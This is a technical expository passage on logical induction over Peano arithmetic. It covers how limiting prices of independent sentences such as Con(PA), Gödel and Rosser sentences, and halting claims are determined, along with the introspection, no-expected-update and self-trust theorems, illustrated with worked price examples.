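The same method works for several sentences at once. Two sentences φ and ψ, for example, have four possible combinations of truth values. Each combination that is consistent with PA gets an anchor and a positive fraction, and the fractions add up to 1. So for any lottery over completions, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor has limiting prices within that margin of the lottery's probabilities for every sentence on the list. This means that the limits of logical inductors are dense in the space of coherent probability measures under weak convergence.

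No logical inductor over PA has limiting prices of $1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and $0 for every false one, because its limiting price is below $1 for any sentence that PA can't prove. But for any million true sentences, some logical inductor has a limiting price of at least 99 cents for each of them. If those sentences are independent of PA, and PA is consistent with all of them being false, another logical inductor has a limiting price of at most 1 cent for each.

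The approximation holds for finitely many sentences, but not for every set of completions. It fails, for example, for the set whose only member is true arithmetic. The one-ticket lottery gives this set probability 1, but every logical inductor gives it probability 0 in the limit.

To see why, suppose some logical inductor gave true arithmetic a probability of 2%. Every other completion is ruled out by some true sentence, so joining enough true sentences with "and" gives a true sentence A with a limiting price below 4%. True arithmetic then accounts for more than half of A's probability. Conditional on A, every true sentence would therefore have a limiting probability above one half, and every false sentence would have one below one half. A computer could converge on the truth value of any sentence by repeatedly checking whether its price conditional on A was above or below one half. That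 would make arithmetical truth limit-computable, which it is not.

Counting also rules out most numbers between 0 and 1 as the limiting price of any sentence in any logical inductor. Those numbers are uncountable, but every logical inductor is a computer program, and there are only countably many programs and sentences. This hardly narrows the choice in practice, because every fraction strictly between 0 and 1 can still be the limiting price of any given independent sentence in some logical inductor.

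### Two markets that disagree

Suppose two markets are logical inductors over PA, possibly with the same deductive process, but one has an anchor at 0.1 for φ and the other has an anchor at 0.9. The first market's price for φ ends up near 0, and the second's ends up near 1. Even if φ is true of the ordinary numbers, as Con(PA) is, the first market's price does not violate the logical induction criterion.

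Someone with access to both markets could buy a share of φ each day for 10 cents in one and sell it for 90 cents in the other, making 80 cents a day without risk. This doesn't count as exploitation under the criterion, which covers only trades at a single market's prices. Neither market loses money in every world, since the first loses 90 cents a share only if φ is true and the second only if φ is false. Similarly, a bookie can profit without risk from any two people who assign different probabilities to the same event, but under the classical Dutch book argument this doesn't make either of them irrational.

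The two markets would still disagree if their traders learned each other's prices. PA can prove the price of φ in either market on any given day, so traders in the first market can learn that φ costs 90 cents in the second. But a theorem about a price is not evidence about φ, and it doesn't make a share bought for 10 cents a safe investment. The first market's price converges to 10 cents whatever its other traders know.

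A joint market would force agreement. If it listed a separate price for φ from each of the original markets, traders would buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the gap closed, as they do with φ and "not not φ". If it had a single price V, the orders of the two anchors would add up to

(0.1 − V) + (0.9 − V) = 2 × (0.5 − V).

This is the same as one anchor at 50 cents that trades twice as much, so the price would settle at 50 cents. But if the first anchor tripled its orders, the total would be 4 × (0.3 − V), and the price would settle at 30 cents. Trading in one market gives everyone the same price, but that price depends on how heavily each side trades.

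Averaging the two markets' prices each day is not a reliable alternative. The post *The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex* gives two logical inductors over PA whose average is exploitable. Given a sequence of sentences that PA decides, one inductor prices the nth sentence at about 50 cents on day n, while the other prices it near $1 if it is a theorem and near zero if it is refutable. The average is therefore about 75 cents for theorems and 25 cents for refutable sentences. A trader can buy the sentences priced near 75 cents, sell those priced near 25, and make about 25 cents on each once the deductive process settles it.

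### Principles that might narrow the choice

One response is that the criterion is only a minimum standard, and some further principle should determine the price. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, given its role in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. But the Occam bounds don't determine the price, because a market that settles at 0.1 and one that settles at 0.9 can both satisfy them, with different constants.

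Solomonoff's own distribution also gives probability zero to the set of PA's completions, if each sentence of arithmetic corresponds to a bit. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that a positive probability would make it possible to write a program that answers 0 for every program that halts with output 0, answers 1 for every program that halts with output 1, and gives some answer for all the others. Turing's argument about halting rules this out. The distribution therefore gives ever smaller probabilities to longer lists of PA's axioms, and dividing by those probabilities may produce unreasonable results.

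Demski proposed a simplicity rule that does produce completions, and *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of it. The process picks a random program, with shorter programs more likely, and treats its output as a list of claims. It accepts the claims if they are consistent with PA and everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards them. It then picks another program and continues forever. The result is a random completion of PA, and the probability that φ belongs to it is a definite number. The process can handle infinite theories because a single program can list all their axioms.

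That number depends on the programming language. In one possible language, any program that doesn't begin with 000 prints φ, while 000 followed by an ordinary program runs that program. Every computation is still possible in this language. But a random program prints φ with probability at least 7/8, and since φ is consistent with PA, the process accepts φ on its first step with at least that probability. A similar language does the same for "not φ".

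Even two natural languages can give different numbers for φ, and neither the criterion nor the theorems of PA give a reason to prefer one over the other. A defender of simplicity can fairly object that the languages above are contrived and that a natural one would give a more sensible number, but would still have to choose which natural language to use.

In ordinary prediction, Solomonoff predictors based on different languages come to agree as they see more data. No similar agreement develops about φ, because every theorem of PA is compatible with both φ and its negation. *Universal Inductors* leaves open the related question of whether any two universal inductors' limiting probabilities for finite bit strings always stay within a constant factor of each other. Even such a bound could still allow probabilities as different as 0.1 and 0.9, which differ only by a factor of nine.

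Requiring a market to resist stronger traders doesn't determine the limiting price either. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* gets price sequences that resist exponential-time traders by leaving out some of a market's days. Leaving out days doesn't change the limit, so the shortened versions of the two markets still settle at 0.1 and 0.9.

Pricing every independent sentence at 50 cents, as a principle of indifference would, is incoherent. Suppose φ, "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" are all independent. The prices of the last two must add up to the price of φ, so the three can't all be 50 cents. Applying indifference to the four combinations of truth values for φ and ψ instead would give prices that depend on which sentences one started with.

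The remaining option is to find reasons for φ itself. Moving to a market over ZFC settles the prices of some sentences that PA leaves undecided, but this requires accepting more axioms, and the market can't provide reasons for accepting them. If ZFC is consistent, an anchor can still hold the price of any sentence independent of ZFC at any fraction between 0 and 1.

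## Gödel sentences, consistency and programs that never halt

PA proves that its Gödel sentence G is equivalent to Con(PA), so the two have the same limiting price in any logical inductor over PA. Both are independent of PA, so that price lies strictly between $0 and $1. The diagonal lemma can produce many Gödel sentences, but they all have the same limiting price because a theory proves all of its Gödel sentences equivalent to its consistency statement, as Blanck (2006) notes in *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates*. In the examples below, this price is 60 cents.

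This price is not the chance that someone will prove G. PA proves that G is equivalent to "PA has no proof of G", so "PA proves G" has a limiting price of 40 cents, even though no such proof exists. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that this distinguishes logical induction from a market in proofs. A sentence can keep a positive price even after mathematicians have shown that the theory never proves it.

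### Why a Rosser sentence costs more

Rosser's sentence, R, has a different price. PA proves that R is equivalent to the claim that, for any proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R whose code number is no larger. This claim holds trivially if R has no proof. Rosser's argument, which PA can formalize, shows that R has no proof in PA if PA is consistent. So PA proves that Con(PA) implies R, and R can't settle at a lower price than Con(PA).

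The converse fails. Rosser's argument also shows that a consistent PA doesn't refute R, which means that PA + R is consistent, and PA can formalize this too. If PA proved that R implies Con(PA), then PA + R would prove Con(PA), and from that its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + R would be inconsistent, which is false because R is independent. PA therefore doesn't refute "R and not Con(PA)", and non-dogmatism gives this sentence a positive limiting price. Since Con(PA) implies R,

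P∞(R) = P∞(Con(PA)) + P∞(R and not Con(PA)),

so R always settles strictly higher. If Con(PA) settles at 60 cents, R might settle at 75.

The extra 15 cents is a bet that the proof of ¬R comes before the proof of R in a model where PA is inconsistent, which would make R true there. Both proofs exist in such a model because every sentence has one. But the order of proofs depends on how logicians code them. Blanck reports that D. Guaspari and Robert Solovay proved in 1979 that some definitions of "proof" make all of a theory's Rosser sentences provably equivalent, while others don't. Two Rosser sentences that are not equivalent can have different limiting prices. Blanck adds that in 2006 it was still an open question whether the usual definition makes them all equivalent, so PA's Rosser sentences may not share a single price.

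### Consistency up to a bound

Con(PA) is the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 of any length. Any computable function f gives a series of bounded versions, where the nth claim is "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols". A computer could check each claim by going through finitely many strings, so PA proves them all. Since the claims are also easy to write down, however fast f grows, provability induction applies, and the price of the nth claim on day n tends to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this belief in finitistic consistency. The result holds even when f(n) is Ack(n, n), which makes the exhaustive check far too long to carry out.

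Gödel sentences have bounded versions too. Let Gₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "PA has no proof of Gₙ with f(n) or fewer symbols". If Gₙ were false, PA would have a proof of it within that length. Checking that proof would give a refutation of Gₙ in PA, so PA would be inconsistent. Gₙ is therefore true, and any proof of it must have more than f(n) symbols. PA does prove Gₙ, because a proof can check every string of up to f(n) symbols. The price of Gₙ on day n tends to $1, but the price of the unbounded Gödel sentence G does not.

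The same argument applies to any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, not only PA. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then for any computable function f, PA proves each claim of the form "ZFC has no contradiction within f(n) symbols", and the day-n price of the nth claim tends to $1. This holds even though the market receives only PA's theorems and ZFC is the stronger theory.

ZFC's proofs can influence prices in a market over PA. Consider a program that searches through ZFC proofs for n steps and outputs the last arithmetical claim it found a proof of, counting only claims that a computer could check in finite time. If ZFC is consistent, every output is true, because ZFC would refute a false one. PA therefore proves every output, and the price of the nth output on day n tends to $1. The price can approach $1 long before a PA proof is found. For example, ZFC can prove Gₙ in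 a few lines by first proving Con(PA), while PA needs more than f(n) symbols.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their results on bounded consistency "unimpressive" on their own, because a very simple program achieves the same thing by treating every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction. But this program can treat an inconsistent theory as consistent for an extremely long time.

A logical inductor does better. If a program can efficiently list infinitely many inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n tends to $1, however long the shortest contradictions are. For example, suppose the nth theory is PA plus the axiom "on input n, the slow program outputs 3", where the slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2. Every such theory is inconsistent, but finding the contradiction in the hundredth might require running the slow program for 2¹⁰⁰ steps.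 The simple program would accept the theory until then, whereas the market prices the nth theory's consistency near $0 by day n, once n is large enough.

The proof again uses provability induction, since PA can prove that an inconsistent theory is inconsistent by verifying a derivation of a contradiction from it. The guarantee therefore covers lists in which every theory is inconsistent. It doesn't ensure that the inductor will quickly classify each theory in a list that mixes consistent and inconsistent ones unpredictably.

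### Every instance and the generalization

In the example market, the limiting prices are as follows.

| Sentence | Limiting price |
|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction within 1,000 symbols | $1 |
| PA has no contradiction within Ack(10, 10) symbols | $1 |
| PA has a contradiction, and the shortest has more than Ack(10, 10) symbols | 40 cents |
| PA has no contradiction of any length | 60 cents |

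Replacing Ack(10, 10) with any larger number would leave the table unchanged. The market assigns a 40% probability that there is a contradiction, but assigns none of that 40% to any particular length.

This is possible because PA has non-standard models. The market's probability distribution over completions of PA gives 40% probability to those in which Con(PA) is false. In a model of such a completion, the "proof" of 0 = 1 is an extra element larger than every ordinary number, so "there is no contradiction within n symbols" is true for every ordinary n. The Gaifman condition would rule out such a distribution, because it requires the probability of a generalization to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true.

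Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that the consistency of PA amounts to a series of separate sentences: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and so on through the ordinary numbers. Con(PA), the single sentence that no number codes such a proof, is strictly stronger because in a non-standard model it also covers the extra elements. PA proves each sentence in the series, so Artemov concludes that the second incompleteness theorem doesn't prevent PA from proving its own consistency. On this reading, a logical inductor over PA also becomes certain in the limit that PA is consistent, since the price of each sentence in the series converges to $1.

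But betting on the whole series requires a single sentence that covers all of it. Artemov gives one, "every sentence in the series is true", and shows that PA proves it equivalent to Con(PA). Its limiting price is therefore 60 cents, and the gap returns. PA does prove that every sentence in the series has a proof in PA, but that claim is no substitute, because it also holds in the models where PA is inconsistent and everything has a proof.

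### Programs that never halt

Con(PA) is also equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. The program searches through all of PA's proofs and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. It halts if and only if PA is inconsistent, so "the search halts" has the same limiting price as "PA is inconsistent", 40 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about programs in general, each for a list of programs that another program can write out efficiently.

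| Programs on the list | Claim about the nth program | Price on day n tends to |
|---|---|---|
| All of them halt | It halts | $1 |
| None halts, and PA proves this of each | It halts | $0 |
| None halts, whether or not PA can prove it | It halts within f(n) steps | $0 |

If a program halts, however long it takes, PA can prove that it does from a record of the whole run, so the claims in the first row are theorems. If a program doesn't halt within f(n) steps, PA can prove that from a record of those steps, so the claims in the last row are refutable. All three theorems then follow from provability induction. They don't conflict with Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem, because each list contains programs of only one kind.

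Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) derive the result on bounded consistency from the last row. If every program on the list is the search for a contradiction, the price of "the search halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero for every computable f.

If a program never halts but PA can't prove this, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of "it halts" above zero. The 2016 paper says that logical inductors put such programs in the "don't hold your breath" category, together with some programs that halt after a very long run. "It halts" may have much the same price for a program that never halts as for one that halts after Ack(10, 10) steps, until the price for the halting program starts to climb to $1.

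The simple algorithm that guesses "it runs forever" until a program halts does better on the search for a contradiction in PA. It is right from the first day, while a logical inductor never becomes certain that the search will fail. But the simple algorithm is wrong about every halting program until it halts, and a logical inductor can recognize a pattern of halting programs much earlier. The simple algorithm also gives no probabilities for the rest of arithmetic, so its answers don't have to be consistent with any.

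### Taking consistency as an axiom

A reasoner who wants to assume Con(PA) can condition on it, which turns a market over PA into one over PA + Con(PA). To prove that the new market is also a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues show how a trader in the original market can imitate any trade at the conditional prices.

Suppose "φ and Con(PA)" costs 30 cents and Con(PA) costs 60. Then the price of φ conditional on Con(PA) is 30/60, or 50 cents. A trader can imitate buying one share of φ at that price by buying one share of "φ and Con(PA)" for 30 cents and selling half a share of Con(PA), also for 30 cents, so the two trades together cost nothing.

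| Con(PA) | φ | Share bought | Half share sold | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | +$1.00 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| true | false | $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| false | either | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Con(PA) is true, the result is the same as buying φ for 50 cents. If Con(PA) is false, the trades cancel out. Suppose an efficient trader exploited the conditional prices. Its imitator would have the same net worth in worlds where Con(PA) is true and zero in the others. The imitator would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

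The full proof handles two complications. On some days, "φ and Con(PA)" may cost more than Con(PA), because the market's prices don't yet reflect how "and" works for these sentences. The conditional price is then capped at $1, and the imitator reduces its purchases so that it loses at most $1 in total from the mismatch. The price of Con(PA) may also be close to zero on some days, which would make the ratio unreliable. Non-dogmatism ensures that this happens on only finitely many days, and changing the prices on those days doesn't affect whether the market is a logical inductor.

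In the conditional market, Con(PA) costs $1. But PA + Con(PA) is a consistent theory with its own Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. The limiting price of this Gödel sentence in the conditional market is again strictly between $0 and $1.

The same method works for the negation. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, although its extra axiom is false. Any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in the larger theory, so PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency. Heck (2013) points out in the post *T + ~Con(T) Refutes Its Goedel Sentence* that such a theory refutes its own Gödel sentence. The price of that sentence therefore goes to zero in a market over PA + ¬Con(PA).

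In *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, Assadi and Salehi (2020) give the general rule that the Gödel sentences of a theory extending PA are independent exactly when the theory doesn't prove its own inconsistency. A Rosser sentence is independent whenever the theory is consistent, as van Oosten (2013) notes in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, so even in a market over PA + ¬Con(PA), the price of the theory's Rosser sentence settles strictly between $0 and $1.

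In this market, the price of a general claim can tend to $0 even though the prices of its instances tend to $1. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so the price of "PA + ¬Con(PA) is inconsistent" tends to $1. But the theory is in fact consistent, so the day-n price of "PA + ¬Con(PA) has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" also tends to $1, for every computable f. The prices therefore assign probability 1 in the limit to a contradiction existing, but on each late day n they assign probability near 1 to there being none within f(n) symbols.

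### A falling series of prices

Adding a theory's consistency statement to it produces a stronger theory with its own consistency statement, so one can repeat the step indefinitely. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ + Con(T₀), let T₂ be T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. Let cₖ be the unconditional limiting price of Con(Tₖ) in a single market over PA. These prices fall at every step but stay above a fixed positive number.

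Any contradiction in Tₖ is also a contradiction in Tₖ₊₁, and PA can prove this. So Con(Tₖ₊₁) implies Con(Tₖ), and the prices can't rise. To see that they actually fall, note that all the axioms of Tₖ₊₁ are true, so it is consistent and doesn't prove Con(Tₖ₊₁). Since Con(Tₖ) is one of its axioms, PA can't refute "Con(Tₖ) and not Con(Tₖ₊₁)". By non-dogmatism,

cₖ − cₖ₊₁ = P∞(Con(Tₖ) and not Con(Tₖ₊₁)) > 0.

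The lower bound comes from uniform non-dogmatism. A program can list Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and so on, and these sentences are all true, so together they are consistent with PA. Therefore, some ε > 0 exists such that every cₖ is at least ε.

Since the prices start below $1 and stay above zero, fewer than 100 steps can lower the price by a cent or more. The ratio cₖ₊₁/cₖ must also tend to 1. This ratio is the limiting price of Con(Tₖ₊₁) in the market conditioned on Con(Tₖ), which is a market over Tₖ₊₁. For example, if the first four prices were 60, 45, 40 and 38 cents, the conditional prices would be 75, 89 and 95 cents. So as a reasoner keeps adding consistency statements as axioms, the limiting price of the next one approaches $1. The theorems don't specify how many steps it takes to get close.

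The prices keep falling even after infinitely many steps. Let T* be the theory that contains all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. T* is consistent and doesn't prove Con(T*), so the sentences "Con(Tₖ) and not Con(T*)", for all k, are together consistent with PA. By uniform non-dogmatism, there is a single δ > 0 such that each of these sentences has a limiting price of at least δ. Con(T*) implies every Con(Tₖ), so its limiting price is at least δ below cₖ, the limiting price of Con(Tₖ), for every k. The price of Con(T*) is still positive, and adding Con(T*) to T* starts another series of falling prices.

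### Whether 10 cents is too low

Mathematicians are nearly certain that PA is consistent. Yet the criterion allows a logical inductor over PA to have a price for Con(PA), the sentence expressing that consistency, that converges to any value strictly between $0 and $1, including 10 cents. A limiting price of 10 cents seems to fail to reflect something that mathematicians know.

Mathematicians have used PA's axioms for more than a century without finding a contradiction. An online question, *How much is known about the "inference rules" of logical induction?*, asks how much such records should count. Its example is the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Computers have confirmed this for all numbers up to 2⁶⁸. The question proposes two rules. Confirming one instance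 should never make the generalization less likely, and confirming more and more instances should bring its probability to 1.

The first rule holds for any coherent probability. A generalization implies each of its instances, so its probability given an instance is its original probability divided by that of the instance, which can't be lower. How far it rises depends on how doubtful the instance was. Suppose a reasoner who has checked nothing has these probabilities for the smallest counterexample to a conjecture:

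| Smallest counterexample | Probability |
|---|---|
| None exists | 30% |
| At most 2⁶⁸ | 50% |
| A larger ordinary number | 5% |
| Beyond every ordinary number | 15% |

Checking every number up to 2⁶⁸ eliminates the second row and raises the conjecture's probability to 30/50, or 60%. Checking all the ordinary numbers would raise it only to 30/45, or about 67%. The second rule would require the last row to be zero.

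In the limit, checking instances of Con(PA) does not raise its price. PA proves every instance, so each has a limiting price of $1, and conditioning on an instance only divides by that $1. PA's record of no known contradictions supports the claim that there are none of the lengths people have dealt with. But that record fits a non-standard model in which PA is inconsistent just as well as it fits the ordinary numbers.

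Garrabrant and colleagues reply that the deductive process "never reveals evidence against the existence of non-standard numbers", so the prices have to allow for them. They joke that a logical inductor asked whether PA is consistent in general "will start waxing philosophical", much as a human philosopher might.

Traders cannot deal only in claims about the ordinary numbers, because no formula of arithmetic picks out those numbers in a non-standard model of PA. Such a formula would hold of 0, and whenever it held of one number it would hold of the next. By PA's induction axioms, it would then hold of every element, including the extra ones.

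This reply shows that the market's prices leave out no evidence contained in PA's theorems, but mathematicians may still have better evidence. They read PA's axioms as statements about the ordinary numbers and think those statements are obviously true, and a set of true sentences can't be inconsistent. The market can't use that reasoning, because it receives the theorems without any account of what they are about.

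Starting from a stronger theory can supply the missing information. In a market over ZFC, the price of Con(PA) goes to $1 because ZFC proves it, and conditioning on Con(PA) has the same effect more directly. Both methods work for any particular sentence that mathematicians have reason to accept, but they don't capture as well the general habit of accepting that a theory is consistent once one has accepted its axioms. Someone with that habit would accept Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and Con(T₂) for the same reason, while a market over PA prices each one lower than the one before.

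Another defense is that a logical inductor that stays open to ¬Con(PA) can safely condition on it later. This matters for sentences whose status is unclear, since someone may later want to add either the sentence or its negation as an axiom. It matters less for Con(PA), because few people want to reason from the assumption that PA is inconsistent. Safe conditioning also requires only that ¬Con(PA) have some positive price, even a billionth of a dollar. The defense therefore explains why Con(PA) can't settle at $1, but not why it may settle at 10 cents.

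The low price does little practical harm, however. Whether a market's price for Con(PA) settles at 10 cents or 99.9 cents, its day-n price for "PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" tends to $1 for every computable f. Late enough, either market prices any search for a contradiction that a person or computer could carry out by a computable deadline as almost certain to fail.

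## Sentences about the market's own prices

A sentence about the price on a named day, such as "φ costs more than 70 cents on day 100", is always decidable, unlike Con(PA), because it is about the output of the market's program. The difficulty is that the market also has to price this sentence on day 100, before anyone can have finished calculating φ's price for that day.

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss sentences about the market's own prices to answer an objection to their results on consistency and halting. Those results show that a logical inductor predicts proofs and programs well. The objection is that Gödel's and Turing's arguments rest on self-reference, and that trusting PA is different from trusting one's own prices.

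### Today's prices

Take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently, and let ψₙ be the sentence "the day-n price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ". The bounds can be fixed numbers or can vary continuously with market prices. Choose any margins δₙ that shrink to zero and that an efficient program can write down. The introspection theorem then provides errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

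- if the price of φₙ is inside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ;
- if the price of φₙ is outside the interval by at least δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ.

Suppose the interval runs from 60 to 80 cents and the margin on some late day is 1 cent. If φₙ costs 70 cents that day, ψₙ costs nearly $1. If φₙ costs 85 cents, ψₙ costs almost nothing. If φₙ costs 79.5 cents, the theorem allows any price for ψₙ.

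The proof uses a trader that buys ψₙ when the price of φₙ is inside the interval. The order is zero at the edge and grows to full size at a distance δₙ inside, so it varies continuously with the price. Every sentence the trader buys is true. The trader waits for each share to settle before buying the next, and if ψₙ kept selling for 90 cents on days when the price of φₙ was well inside the interval, it would make 10 cents a share. A similar trader sells ψₙ when the price of φₙ is outside. Near the edge both orders are tiny, so neither trader can correct a mistake there.

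### Sentences that are true when they are cheap

Some sentences always put the price at the edge. They are versions of the sentence χ that showed why trades must be continuous, with one for each day and any fraction p between 0 and 1 in place of 50 cents. For each n, PA proves

χₙ ↔ (Pₙ(χₙ) < p).

So χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues compare these sentences to the liar sentence and to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that the execution will come on a day the prisoner does not expect. They prove that the price Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p.

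With p = 0.8, a share of χₙ pays $1 if it costs less than 80 cents on day n, and nothing otherwise.

| Price on day n | χₙ is | Buyer's gain per share | Seller's gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | true | +30 cents | −30 cents |
| 79 cents | true | +21 cents | −21 cents |
| 81 cents | false | −81 cents | +81 cents |
| 90 cents | false | −90 cents | +90 cents |

If the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and make at least 21 cents a share. If it were 81 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell on those days and make at least 81 cents a share. Both traders can limit their risk by waiting for each share to settle before trading again, and every share does settle because χₙ is decidable. A logical inductor can't let either trader profit this way forever, so the price eventually stays between 79 and 81 cents. The same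 argument works for any narrower band around 80 cents.

The band can even shrink very quickly. On day n, a trader can place a full order once the price is 2⁻ⁿ dollars below 80 cents, since an efficient program can write down that margin. So from some day on, the price must be within 2⁻ⁿ dollars of 80 cents. If that day comes before day 100, the gap on day 100 is less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

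But the price can't settle at exactly 80 cents. If it did, every later χₙ would be false, because 80 cents is not below 80 cents, and a trader could keep selling shares for 80 cents without ever having to pay out. So the price has to keep falling slightly below 80 cents on some days and not on others.

By the introspection theorem, the price of "χₙ costs between 79 and 81 cents today" tends to $1, while "χₙ costs less than 80 cents today" costs about 80 cents. The market's beliefs about the price of χₙ can therefore be accurate to many decimal places without settling whether that price is below 80 cents.

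The 80-cent price of each χₙ is also temporary, since it goes to $1 or $0 once the deductive process has proved or disproved χₙ.

### How often the sentences are true

A price of 80 cents is fair if about 80% of the sentences are true. A buyer of 100 shares would then gain 20 cents on 80 of them and lose 80 cents on the other 20, so the gains and losses would both be $16.

Suppose instead that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ were above 85% on every late day. A trader could start on some day m and buy 1/(100m) of a share on each of the next 100m days, for a total of one share at about 80 cents. Because this batch is 100 times as long as everything before it, at least 84% of its sentences must be true, so it pays out at least 84 cents. The trader could wait for the whole batch to settle and then start another, making about 4 cents each time. If the proportion stayed below 75%,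 a trader could profit by selling in batches.

So the proportion can't stay above or below 80% by any fixed amount. It also can't jump over 80%, because one more sentence changes the proportion among the first n by at most 1/n. It must therefore keep returning to values as close to 80% as we like, which makes 80% a limit point. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from recurring unbiasedness, their general theorem about sequences of decidable sentences.

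This doesn't show that the proportion converges to 80%. It could drift away during long runs of true or false sentences and come back later. Another of their theorems guarantees convergence on days spaced far enough apart for a trader to work out each result before the next.

Recurring unbiasedness also applies when an efficient rule that depends continuously on prices selects infinitely many days. For example, the rule could select every even-numbered day, or give more weight to days when some other sentence has a low price. The proportion of true sentences among those selected again has 80% as a limit point. If a rule could find days on which 90% of the sentences were true in the long run, a trader could use it to profit. In this sense, no efficient trader can tell whether the price will be above or below 80 cents.

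A rule that could react to the exact price could select the days when χₙ costs less than 80 cents. But a permitted rule has to change gradually over a range of prices around 80 cents, and the price's distance from 80 cents eventually becomes much smaller than the width of any such range an efficient program can specify.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10am tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." Confidence that the claim is true would be a reason to doubt it, and confidence that it is false would be a reason to believe it, so your probability should end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

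### Tomorrow's prices

A market can also have beliefs about what a sentence will cost later. To define the expected value of an unknown number X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues average the prices of n sentences:

Eₙ(X) = (Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")) / n.

If, on day 100, a market assigns probability 1 to X being 0.6, then 60 of these sentences cost $1 and the other 40 cost nothing, so the expected value is 0.6.

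Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. The theorem they call no expected net update states that

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n)) → 0.

A logical inductor doesn't keep pricing sentences at 50 cents while expecting them to cost 70 cents later. If it did, a trader could buy φₙ for 50 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a contract that pays whatever φₙ costs on day f(n). The contract is a bundle of the shares used to define the expected value. On day f(n), the market's beliefs about its current prices are accurate, so φₙ and the contract cost nearly the same. The trader then sells φₙ, buys back the contract and keeps about 20 cents. The trader only needs to recognize day f(n) when it arrives, so the theorem requires that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).

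Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for new evidence. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already believe it today. In logical induction, the later change in belief can come from more computation alone.

A reasoner can expect no net update to its probabilities and still deeply distrust its future beliefs. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is certain that it will react to the answer by moving to 0 if φ is true and to 1 if φ is false. Its expected later probability is 0.5, the same as today's, so it expects no net update even though it expects to be completely wrong.

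The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned today that φ would later cost more than p, it would price φ at p or more today. Suppose φ costs 10 cents now but has an 8% chance of costing clearly more than 95 cents later. Then a share that pays only if φ is true and φ's later price is that high should cost at least 95% of 8 cents, or 7.6 cents. In the perverse case, the share would be worthless, because φ is false whenever its later price is high.

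The corresponding principle for proofs is "if PA proves φ, then φ". PA can't prove this principle when φ is 0 = 1, because it then amounts to Con(PA). Self-trust avoids this obstacle by replacing proof with a high later price, and certainty with a price of at least p.

### Why self-trust needs a soft threshold

The rough version of self-trust fails if "more than p" or "at least p" has an exact cutoff. Let λₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "λₙ costs less than 50 cents on day f(n)". Its price on day f(n) tends to 50 cents, by the argument for χₙ. Its price on day n therefore also tends to 50 cents, by the "no expected net update" property.

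Now suppose the market received the information on day n that λₙ would later cost at least 50 cents. Self-trust with an exact cutoff would require it to price λₙ at 50 cents or more, but this information is the negation of λₙ, so λₙ would be false. The sentence "λₙ later costs at least 50 cents" costs about 50 cents, so the exact version would require "λₙ, and λₙ later costs at least 50 cents" to cost at least half as much, or 25 cents. But that second sentence is a contradiction, so its price tends to zero.

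The actual theorem therefore uses a quantity s that is 0 if the later price of φₙ is p or less, 1 if it is p + δ or more, and rises in a straight line in between. If we count φₙ as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, then

Eₙ(s × φₙ) ≥ p × Eₙ(s),

up to an error that tends to zero.

If p = 0.45 and δ = 0.1 for λₙ, s rises from 0 at 45 cents to 1 at 55 cents. The later price is extremely close to 50 cents, so s is about 0.5 whether λₙ is true or false. The left side is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side is about 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, so the inequality holds. If p = 0.5 instead, s and both sides are close to zero.

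Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the exact principle would be undesirable as well as false. Someone who knew the exact later price of λₙ could use it to work out whether λₙ is true, and so do better than the later market, but knowing only that the price would be very close to 50 cents would not be enough to do this.

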